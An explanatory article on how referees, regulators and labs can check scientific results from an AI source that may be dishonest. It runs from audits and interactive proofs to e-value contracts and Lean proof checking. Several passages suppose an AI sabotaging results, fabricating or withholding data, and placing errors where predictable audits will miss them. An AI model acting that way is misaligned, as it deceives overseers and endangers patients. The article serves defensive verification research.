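# Checking scientific results supplied by an AI whose honesty cannot be assumed

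## What it means to check a result without trusting its source

Validating AI-supplied science means deciding whether to accept a proof, a data analysis, a biological mechanism or a drug candidate from an AI system without assuming that the system reports honestly. The AI system is the source, and whoever makes the decision is the checker, which may be a referee, a regulator, a laboratory or a computer program. The problem is older than AI. Journals have to deal with authors who invent data, and drug regulators with companies that profit from approval. AI systems produce more results to check, and they may also know the subject better than their checkers. Researchers disagree about whether people can check a very advanced AI's output at all, but much of what makes a check good or bad doesn't depend on who is right.

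In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes a compound, C-17, for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. According to the AI, C-17 works by blocking a protein called Q. The proposal comes with three files. The first is a spreadsheet of readings from an assay, a laboratory test that measures how much collagen (the main material of scars) lung cells make at different doses. The second is a script that analyzes these readings and calculates the main result, a 40% reduction in collagen at the top dose (p = 0.003). The third is a software prediction that C-17 is unlikely to damage the liver.

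Checking the result means checking at least five claims in the package, any of which could be false while the others are true. One is that the data are real, meaning that somebody measured what the spreadsheet records. Checking that requires the laboratory's raw instrument files, its purchase records and perhaps the leftover samples. Rerunning the script doesn't help, because it would run just as well on invented numbers. Another claim is that the analysis is right. This is the easiest to check, because anybody with the two files can repeat the calculation, read the code and compare it with the written description without a laboratory.

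Even if the data are real and the analysis is correct, the proposed mechanism could be wrong. Collagen might fall because C-17 poisons the cells, and sick cells make less of everything. A checker could remove protein Q from the cells and add the compound again. If collagen still falls by 40%, blocking Q is not the explanation. Finding out whether C-17 helps patients requires a trial that randomly assigns people to the compound or a placebo. Checking safety also requires observations, first in animals and then in people, and these can miss rare harms. A trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver failure is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1 in 100.

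Some of these checks take far more time and money than others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where verifying a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A busy checker may run only the easy check on C-17's script and treat its result as an answer to the other four.

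### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) makes this slip easier to spot by distinguishing three objects in every check. The claim is what the source says is true, in words, formulas, tables or figures. The artefact is the thing the check examines, such as a formal theorem, a script, a dataset or a vial of compound. The verdict is what the check reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p below 0.05".

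The artefact may not match the claim, or the verdict on the artefact may be wrong. Well-tested software prevents the second error, since a good statistics package computes the correct p-value for whatever data and test it receives, but it does not prevent the first. Suppose C-17's write-up claims an effect in cells from twelve patients, while the script drops two patients whose cells did not respond. Then p = 0.003 is a correct verdict on the data from ten patients, although the claim covers twelve.

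Even a claim written with no intent to deceive can be true on one reading and false on another. Eigner and colleagues ran three mathematical tools on the claim that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or 0.36788 to five places. Two of the tools, one of them the proof assistant Lean (a program that checks formal proofs step by step), refuted the claim when 0.37 was taken as exact and proved it when 0.37 was taken as rounded. The third found the value but could not show that it was the maximum. Only a person who knows what the author meant can choose between the readings.

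An artefact can also stop matching its claim through training or repetition, without any plan. When an AI system keeps revising its formal version of a statement until the software accepts it, the process rewards any change that gets it accepted, even one that alters the meaning. Eigner and colleagues suggest that a checker freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, have someone translate each artefact literally back into plain language, and then perturb the inputs. With C-17, the checker might shuffle the dose labels and rerun the script. If the script still prints p = 0.003, the calculation never used the doses.

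But a dishonest source could still pass all of these checks. A spreadsheet of invented readings can match the claim word for word, and the script can compute the correct p-value from it, which closes both gaps even though the claim is false. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that empirical claims that need validation against data are among those their tools do not cover.

### Kinds of wrong result

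What a checker should do next depends on how a result came to be wrong. Honest error is the familiar cause. For example, on 7 October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had produced, a day after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

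Fabrication means reporting data or work that never existed. C-17's spreadsheet would be a fabrication if nobody had ever put cells in the dishes. Misattribution is subtler because the number is real. In a misattribution, the 40% drop did occur, but in an experiment on a different compound. A checker who asks only whether a measurement exists will find one and miss the error. To catch it, the checker needs provenance, the recorded path from a reported number back to the measurement or run that produced it.

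Withholding means leaving out something true that would have changed the checker's decision. Suppose the AI tested 400 compounds and reported only C-17. If the assay passes an inert compound 5% of the time, about 20 of 400 inert compounds would pass by luck, and nothing in C-17's own spreadsheet would look wrong. Real announcements also omit this kind of information, often innocently. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten long-standing problems, each with a machine-checked proof. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had given no count of the problems on which it had spent the same money and failed. Such a count hardly matters for a theorem, since a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed, but it could entirely explain why a compound passed a statistical test.

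Sabotage is deliberately introducing a flaw or omission into a result to mislead or harm the people who rely on it. It can involve fabrication, misattribution, withholding information, or something that looks like an honest mistake. For example, if the AI had reason to expect liver damage from C-17, it could choose a prediction method because that method would miss the damage. The safety file would then be misleading even if every number in it were accurate.

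A check that finds an error may not show whether it was deliberate, because a sign typed wrongly by accident looks the same as one typed wrongly on purpose. The motive hardly matters for that paper, since the argument fails either way, but it matters a great deal for everything else from the same source. An accidental error leads a checker to correct the line and perhaps look harder at similar steps, whereas a deliberate one makes every unexamined result from that source suspect.

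People build their checks around the mistakes they have seen, and accidental mistakes tend to leave traces, such as impossible values, totals that do not add up, or a figure that contradicts its caption. Someone hiding a flaw would make sure that the totals add up. So even if a check finds 90% of accidental errors, we do not know what share of deliberate errors it would find.

### Independent evidence

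What gives a check its force is independent evidence: evidence that the source did not produce, select or alter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why. After a favourable verdict,

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × P(verdict if true) / P(verdict if false).

Suppose a checker gives C-17 a 10% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then sees p = 0.003. If a dishonest source could have filled the spreadsheet with any numbers it liked, a favourable result is equally likely whether or not the compound works, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. Now suppose an outside laboratory makes the compound itself and runs an assay that passes 80% of working compounds and 5% of inert ones. A pass is 16 times as likely if the compound works, so it raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The second result may look the same as the first in a spreadsheet, but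 it counts as evidence because the source did not produce it.

A complete formal proof can be checked even when an untrusted source wrote all of it, because the proof contains everything needed to test it. The checker supplies the rules of logic and a program to apply them, and the source controls neither. Eigner and colleagues describe this as pairing an untrusted finder with a small trusted checker, so that a mistake by the finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The proved statement may still differ from the original claim, which is the gap between claim and artefact described earlier. A column of assay readings cannot be checked in the same way, because nothing in it shows that the readings came from a dish of cells.

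A second AI system can find slips in C-17's script, but it is reading the same spreadsheet, so it can do little to establish whether anyone did the experiment. Eigner and colleagues go further and reject agreement between AI systems as evidence that an artefact matches its claim, because two systems that misread the claim in the same way will agree. Agreement between tools is evidence that the verdict is right, but only if the tools use different methods, such as formal proof and numerical calculation. Even then, some caution is needed because, as Eigner and colleagues note, independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways.

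Independence matters even more when the source chooses its errors. Ordinary quality control assumes that errors fall at random, and a modest sample is often enough to detect such errors. Suppose C-17's spreadsheet has 1,000 rows and the laboratory lets a checker compare 50 of them, picked at random, with the instrument files. If each row has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so the audit finds a problem about 92% of the time. A source that chooses its errors may need to change only one row to alter the conclusion, and the same audit would catch that change only 5% of the time. If the source can predict which 50 rows will be checked, it can change one of the others, and the audit will never catch it.

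Choosing the rows at random, after the source has handed over the data, rules out the worst of these cases but leaves the 5%. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either, because errors that all push in one direction do not cancel as readings accumulate, the way random errors tend to. Asking how often the source is wrong makes sense when errors are random, but when the source may have chosen them, it is better to ask which error would do the most damage and still pass.

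### The October 2026 release

All of this takes effort, and AI systems can now produce results much faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems. Three were withdrawn, leaving 719. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

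Software had checked fewer than half of the main results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's count of 300 main results with a version in Lean, about 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* later put the share at about a third, without giving a count. In August, all ten results had come with a Lean version. That leaves about 400 main results for people to check, and the release's repository included a warning, quoted by Eigner and colleagues, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier batch of research-level proofs, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

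The company published without waiting for that review. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing the results before people had finished checking them or even understood them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, supported the decision, arguing that people would otherwise waste effort proving what a machine had already proved. His argument is reasonable if the proof is sound, but publishing early leaves the paper's readers to determine whether it is.

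Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the machine-checked results matched the original problems. This is more worrying for some papers than for others. For one of the most striking results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging, and an outsider had already replicated the check. They also counted 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics.

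OpenAI was more open about its failures this time. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published on roughly one in eleven. But it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The manuscripts also depend on one another. The 62-page proof concerning Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed either result.

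## Theory: what a checker can establish against a dishonest source

For some problems, checking a result takes much less work than finding it, which makes a backlog of hundreds of unchecked results less of a concern. Nobody knows a practical way to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. The check works no matter who proposed the factors or why. Theoretical computer scientists have spent decades working out how far this advantage extends when the source may be cleverer than the checker and may lie. They have proved very strong guarantees for calculations, but the guarantees for claims about the world depend on conditions that someone checking AI-supplied science may struggle to meet.

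### Freivalds' test

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, takes up much of the computing time in science. The standard method needs about *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a source's claim that a matrix *C* equals the product *AB* without redoing the work. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r* (Raskhodnikova, *Randomness in Computing*, 2022). When *n* is 10,000, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

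For example, let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *B* be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source reports a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If the checker's coin tosses give *r* = (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) while *Cr* is (22, 51), and the checker rejects *C*. If *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the wrong product passes. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

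No wrong product can do better than that, however large the matrices. The proof in the University of Washington's *lecture 13* is short. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the table of errors. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including

(*Dr*)<sub>*i*</sub> = *d*<sub>*i*1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*in*</sub>*r*<sub>*n*</sub>.

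Once the coin tosses have set every entry of *r* except *r*<sub>*j*</sub>, the rest of the sum is fixed. Because *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> isn't zero, at most one of the two values of *r*<sub>*j*</sub> can make the total zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. Each further round with a fresh *r* at least halves that probability. After 20 rounds it is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and for *n* = 10,000 those rounds take less than 1% of the original work.

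A faster version draws the entries of *r* from a large set of numbers (a finite field) instead of just 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a way to check language-model calculations that a user runs on someone else's computer, gives the error bound as one divided by the size of the set. With two billion numbers in the set, a single round is enough for almost any purpose. When the claim concerns a matrix times a single column, though, the test takes as much work as the calculation.

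The audit of C-17's spreadsheet checked 50 of 1,000 rows, so it had a 5% chance of finding a single altered row. Freivalds' test has a 50% chance per round of finding a single altered entry among 100 million, because multiplying by the random column adds up entries from all over the matrix. Both checks work only if the source can't predict them. If it knew that the checker would use *r* = (1, 0), it could put any errors in the second column without being caught.

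### Completeness, soundness and interactive proofs

Computer scientists describe such a procedure by two properties. Completeness means the checker accepts a true claim from an honest source with high probability. Soundness means the checker accepts a false claim with at most a small, known probability, whatever the source does. Freivalds' test has perfect completeness, since a correct product always passes, and after 20 rounds its soundness error is below one in a million. That probability depends only on the checker's own coin tosses, not on how honest or intelligent the source is, so it would hold against a very advanced AI system too.

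An interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, extends this to a conversation. The checker asks questions that depend on private coin tosses, and the source has to answer each one without knowing how the coins fell. Suppose an AI system claims that it can tell C-17 from a chemically similar inert powder by its spectrum, and that to the checker the two spectra look identical. The checker tosses a coin in private, measures one substance or the other accordingly, and sends the AI the unlabelled spectrum. If the spectra really don't differ, the AI can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is again below one in a million. If it does get all 20 right, the checker knows that there is a difference without having learned to see it. (Whether C-17 does anything for the lungs is another matter.)

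The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that conversations of this kind, known as interactive proofs, let a checker with a moderate amount of time settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem as a reason to hope that interactive proofs can also help a checker verify what a machine has learned from data.

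Scientific claims are harder to check than claims about a Hex position, which both sides can read in full, because they concern a population of patients or compounds and the checker sees only a sample. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that a general protocol for outsourced computing can confirm that the source ran the promised calculation, but cannot detect whether the data were skewed.

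### PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a different guarantee, which they call PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of machine learning. The setting is a population *D* of labelled cases (*x*, *y*). Here *x* might be the structure of a compound, and *y* might record whether it damages liver cells. A model *h* predicts *y* from *x*, and its loss *L*<sub>*D*</sub>(*h*) is the chance that it gets a randomly chosen case wrong. Let *L*<sub>*D*</sub>(*H*) be the lowest loss that any model in some class *H* can achieve. A model is then ε-good if

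*L*<sub>*D*</sub>(*h*) ≤ *L*<sub>*D*</sub>(*H*) + ε.

A protocol PAC-verifies the class *H* if two conditions hold for every population *D* and every ε and δ above zero. With an honest source, the checker obtains an ε-good model with probability at least 1 − δ. With any other source, even one with unlimited computing power, the checker either rejects or obtains an ε-good model, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

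A checker can easily measure the loss of a given model. Measuring it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 fresh labelled cases, regardless of how many parameters the model has. The best achievable loss is harder to measure. A model that gets 15% of cases wrong may be close to the best possible or it may be poor, and the checker would normally have to search the whole class *H* to find out.

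The source can do that search and then prove the answer. Suppose a rule predicts disease whenever a blood marker exceeds some cut-off, and the source says that no cut-off can get the error below 10%. As proof, it points to two groups, sick people with a marker below 3 and healthy people with a marker above 5, each making up 10% of the population. A cut-off below 3 misclassifies the whole healthy group, and a cut-off of 3 or higher misclassifies the whole sick group, so every cut-off gets at least 10% of the population wrong. The checker only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which takes a modest sample.

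Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models made of *d* separate cut-offs, where the source supplies *d* such pairs of groups. Learning the model without help requires a number of samples proportional to *d*. The checker can verify all the pairs together with roughly √*d* samples, because testing whether a population matches a full description takes less data than writing the description. With 10,000 cut-offs, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the protocol guarantees only a loss within about twice the best achievable.

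*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) cites a similar reduction in samples for simpler facts about a population, such as how many different types it contains. If there could be *N* types, a checker working alone needs close to *N* samples, while one with an untrusted source needs about √*N*.

The saving has limits. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, states a lower bound that he proved with Saachi Mutreja. If the protocol has to work for every population, the checker needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² samples, whatever the class of models, where *d* is now a general measure of the class's complexity. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with hardly any saving, where the checker needs about as many samples as the learner. The checker can need far fewer samples when it already knows how the inputs are distributed. For a rule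 that depends on only *k* of *n* yes/no variables, with uniformly distributed inputs, Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which the number of samples the checker needs grows with 2<sup>*k*</sup> and doesn't depend on *n*. A rule involving five genes would then take no more samples to check among 20,000 genes than among 50, though real genomes are far from uniformly distributed.

In high dimensions the checker also has to decide what kind of discrepancy to look for. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, note that testing whether *n* yes/no features are uniformly distributed takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> samples, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> for 100 features. The task becomes feasible if the checker tests only whether some rule from a limited family, such as small decision trees, can distinguish the data from the claimed distribution.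 Bun and colleagues show that tests of this kind can be turned into PAC verification protocols. These tests miss discrepancies that no rule in the family can detect, and a dishonest source would prefer to introduce one of those.

### The checker's own samples

All of these protocols require the checker to obtain samples independently of the source, and the theory quantifies how many it needs. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) calls a protocol with no samples the "Holy Grail" and leaves it for future work. It suggests, as one possibility, that the checker collect samples only in some rounds and make its questions look the same in every round, so that the source cannot tell which rounds use real data.

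Goldwasser and colleagues already use secrecy in this way in a simpler protocol. Suppose a checker wants toxicity results for 10,000 compounds and can afford to test only 120. The checker tests those 120, mixes them at random with the rest, sends the whole list to the source, and rejects everything if any of the 120 answers comes back wrong. If more than 2.5% of the source's answers are false, the chance that it gets through is at most

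(1 − 120/10,000)<sup>250</sup> < *e*<sup>−3</sup>,

or about 5%. The same 120 tests would do for a list of 100,000.

This is inexpensive, and it looks like the easiest protocol in this literature for a laboratory to adopt. Real assays are noisy, so the checker would have to tolerate a few honest mismatches, which weakens the bound somewhat. A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A source could lie about 100 of the 10,000 compounds and have roughly a 30% chance of escaping detection, and if it lied about only one, the checker would miss it almost 99% of the time. So few false results would hardly affect the accuracy of a model trained on the whole list, but even one would matter if it were about C-17 and patients were going to take that compound.

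Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using PAC verification to check scientific studies, which might take fewer resources than fully replicating them. A modest sample is already enough to test a single stated effect, so they see the benefit in checking claims that no other explanation fits the data better. One of their examples is a study that links playing the accordion to cancer, when accordion players may just be older than other people. Another is a negative claim, such as that no genetic variant on a certain chromosome is associated with a disease. Such claims are hard to check by repeating the study because they cover so many alternatives. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the method does not address most causes of failed replications.

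### Two sources with opposing interests

If each sample takes weeks of laboratory work, even √*d* samples may be too many. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows that a checker can need only one experiment if it sets two sources against each other. The paper's example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Confirming a prediction often requires making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

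In the simplest version of the protocol, the checker draws a random set of proteins and asks both sources what each model predicts and what the true answers are. If the sources agree on everything, the checker uses their answers to pick the better model. If they disagree, the checker chooses one disputed answer, finds out the truth, and from then on believes the source that was right. For comparison, Canetti and colleagues describe an earlier method with one source. To get the error within 0.01 with that method, the checker would need about 100 results of its own and another 10,000 from the source, ignoring constants.

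The protocol depends on one of the two sources being honest. Canetti and colleagues remark that such guarantees often seem to hold when both sources are self-interested, provided that their interests are opposed. It's not obvious that two AI systems would have opposed interests, especially if they are copies of the same model or were trained similarly. If both lie, the one that is right about the disputed protein may be wrong about all the others, and if they tell the same lie, there is no dispute to investigate. A noisy experiment could also settle the dispute in favour of the wrong source.

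### A company that knows more than its regulator

Soundness protects the checker against any source. Much of science relies on a weaker protection, a statistical test with a fixed false-positive rate. The number of false claims that pass such a test depends on who chooses to submit claims to it. Statisticians have studied this problem as principal-agent hypothesis testing. The principal is the checker, such as a drug regulator, and the agent is the source, such as a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does.

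*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a company that can pay $10 million to run a clinical trial of its drug. The company knows whether the drug is effective. The trial leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to make 0.05 × $100 million − $10 million, a loss of $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect a gain of $40 million, so it does.

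Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, the 20 ineffective drugs produce one approval and the effective drug produces 0.8, so 1/1.8, or 56%, of approved drugs don't work, even though nobody has falsified anything and the false-positive rate really is 5%. If the regulator lowers that rate to 0.5%, a company that knows its drug is worthless expects to lose $5 million again and drops out. The break-even false-positive rate is the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, which here is 1%.

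Companies are rarely so sure about their own drugs. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, assume that the company has only a private estimate of its chances, and prove an upper limit on the share of approvals that are false. Roughly, a company that is indifferent to risk will pay $10 million for a trial that could earn it $1 billion only if it puts its chance of approval at 1% or more. If the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the chance that the drug is worthless but gets approved anyway is at most 0.5%, which is no more than half the total chance of approval. So if the company's estimate is accurate, at least half of the approvals are deserved, and the decision to pay for the trial is itself some evidence about the drug.

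A strict threshold can also keep good drugs off the market, including drugs whose sales would be too small to justify a long trial. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count these lost drugs in a model where companies choose the size of their trials. In this model, a company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment always runs the smallest trial allowed. Using data on three major categories of drugs, they found that the usual threshold of 0.05 fits well with median revenues in those markets. A threshold that suits the median drug could still be too loose for a very profitable one.

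### E-values

Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the company's reward according to the strength of its evidence, to avoid adjusting the threshold for every market. They measure that strength with an e-value, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the drug doesn't work. As Ramdas and Wang describe in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), an e-value can be interpreted as the payout from a $1 bet against the hypothesis that the drug doesn't work. If the hypothesis is true, the bet pays back at most $1 on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

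For example, the outside assay of C-17 has pass rates of 80% and 5%, so the likelihood ratio is 16 for a pass and 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, for a fail. These ratios form an e-value because their average for an inert compound is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1. A simpler e-value for the same assay is 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which also averages 1.

In the proposed contract, the company pays for the trial and receives a license to earn at most the trial's cost multiplied by the e-value. With the simple e-value and a $10 million trial, a pass allows profits of up to $200 million. A company that knowingly tests a worthless drug gains nothing on average, because it gets back 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, the cost of the trial. With an effective drug, the average is $160 million. If that's too small a reward for a valuable drug, the company could choose a stricter test from the regulator's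 menu. Passing a test with a false-positive rate of 0.5% can count as an e-value of 200 and allow profits of up to $2 billion.

Bates and colleagues prove that a contract makes bluffing unprofitable if and only if its rewards, divided by the cost of the trial, are e-values. The regulator doesn't need to know how many drugs are bad. The contract also works when a company submits many drugs, because each worthless one returns, on average, no more than its trial cost. This is still a proposal, since regulators don't usually cap a company's profits according to its trial data.

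Real trials run for years, and a company may want to stop as soon as the results look good. The original contract did not account for this. An ordinary p-value is not valid if the company keeps checking the results and stops at the best moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, replace the e-value with an e-process, a running score that is still an e-value whenever the company chooses to stop. For a worthless drug, the chance that the score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A regulator who has charged $10 million could therefore promise $40 million when the score first reaches 10 and another $120 million when it reaches 20. The expected payout for a worthless drug is at most $4 million plus $6 million, which is no more than the charge, so a company still can't expect to profit from a drug it knows is worthless.

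None of this works if the company can make up its data, because it could then report a passing result and collect the whole $200 million for a worthless drug. Bates and colleagues state that their model has no hidden action that affects the outcome of the trial, and Hossain and colleagues set falsification aside because of its legal and reputational risks.

### When the source does not pay for failure

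These models are about companies that spend their own money, so we can only infer how far they apply to AI-supplied science. Bluffing becomes unprofitable in the models because the company that knows its drug is worthless is also the one that loses $10 million. A dishonest AI system may know that C-17 is useless, but a company or a university pays for the trial. A regulator could require a deposit from the developer, who would then have a reason to screen candidates more carefully. But the developer may also have been deceived, and the deposit would then punish someone who couldn't have told the regulator that the drug was useless.

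A source that wants to mislead people may also not care about money. The contract makes bluffing unprofitable on average, but an individual bluff can still succeed. A system that wanted one harmful compound approved could accept 19 rejections to get it, particularly if proposing another compound took almost no effort.

Without deterrence, the number of false results that pass depends on how many are submitted and on the test's false-positive rate. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 worthless compounds and the checker tests each one with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On average, 25 of them pass. If the system also proposes ten compounds that work, and the test has 80% power, about eight of those pass too, so about 76% of the compounds that pass (25 of 33) are worthless.

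A second, independent test of the 33 reduces the false share to about 9%. At the same false-positive rate, it leaves an average of about 0.6 worthless compounds (25 × 0.025) and 6.4 working ones. The second round also takes less work, since it covers 33 compounds instead of 1,010. However, it rejects some working compounds, bringing the average loss over both rounds to 3.6 of the original ten, and there is still a 46% chance that at least one worthless compound passes both tests. With a million submissions, around 625 worthless compounds would pass both.

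The second test uses fresh data collected after the source has named its candidate, so it helps even if the checker never learns how many compounds the AI tried. A worthless compound has a 2.5% chance of passing the new test no matter how many others failed before it. Correcting for 1,000 attempts, by contrast, requires an honest count, which a dishonest source can withhold.

The multiplication is valid only if a worthless compound that passed the first test is no more likely than any other worthless compound to pass the second. A compound that glows under the assay's lamp, and so produces a false signal, will do the same in a second laboratory that uses the same assay. All 25 false successes could pass again if they share such a flaw. These flaws are common enough by accident, and a source that knew both tests in advance could look for them deliberately. A second test by a different method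 is therefore more useful than a stricter threshold on the first. If the errors were pure chance, a single test at 0.0625% would let through the same 0.6 compounds on average, but it would not remove the false signal from compounds that glow.

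## Machine-checked proofs and rerun computations

A formal proof has no hidden steps, unlike a cell assay, in which a compound that glows under the lamp can fool two laboratories because neither can see everything that happens in the dish. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. There are usually so many steps that a proof assistant has to do the checking, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

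Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems became able to write formal proofs from an ordinary paper, a task known as autoformalisation. Hales reports that Anthropic announced in September a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken its AI 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, so hardly anyone will read it, and confidence in it depends on the program that checked it.

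### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose an AI system has to prove that 2 < 7. Lean's library contains a theorem that, for any numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. The AI can cite this theorem with *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *c* = 7, and supply proofs of 2 < 5 and 5 < 7. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept a proof, checks that the two supplied proofs match the theorem's conditions. If the AI supplied proofs of 2 < 5 and 6 < 7 instead, the middle numbers would differ and the kernel would reject the step. The kernel checks the proofs of 2 < 5 and 5 < 7 in the same way, and so on down to the axioms.

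The kernel makes the same comparison whether the AI guessed the 5, found it by searching through a billion candidates, or was trying to deceive the reader. It checks every step and, unlike Freivalds' test, uses no randomness, so if it works correctly and the axioms are consistent, no false theorem can pass.

Lean lets an author leave gaps in a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows a proof of 2 = 2 that consists only of the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for any proof, even of a false statement. These gaps are easy to catch because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. Eigner and colleagues count a Lean result as a proof only if it contains no "sorry" and depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

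### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The most famous result to be accepted in this way is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

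A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The source had no control over this, because the statement was already part of Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced it the year before. The second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. (For the Fermat proof, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.) The third question is whether the code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote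 a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

The last question is whether the proof is valid. Compiling a Lean project runs its author's code, which could interfere with the check if it is malicious. The communities therefore exported only the logical steps to a file that cannot run code, and several checkers accepted the file.

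Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check that also covers the generalized hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no error. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof. That would be a weakness if his were the only check, but he published his scripts, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran their own checks.

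None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, but its 265-page second draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A mathematician can now rely on the theorem without being able to follow the argument, and with about as little trust in its source as possible.

### When the checker has a bug

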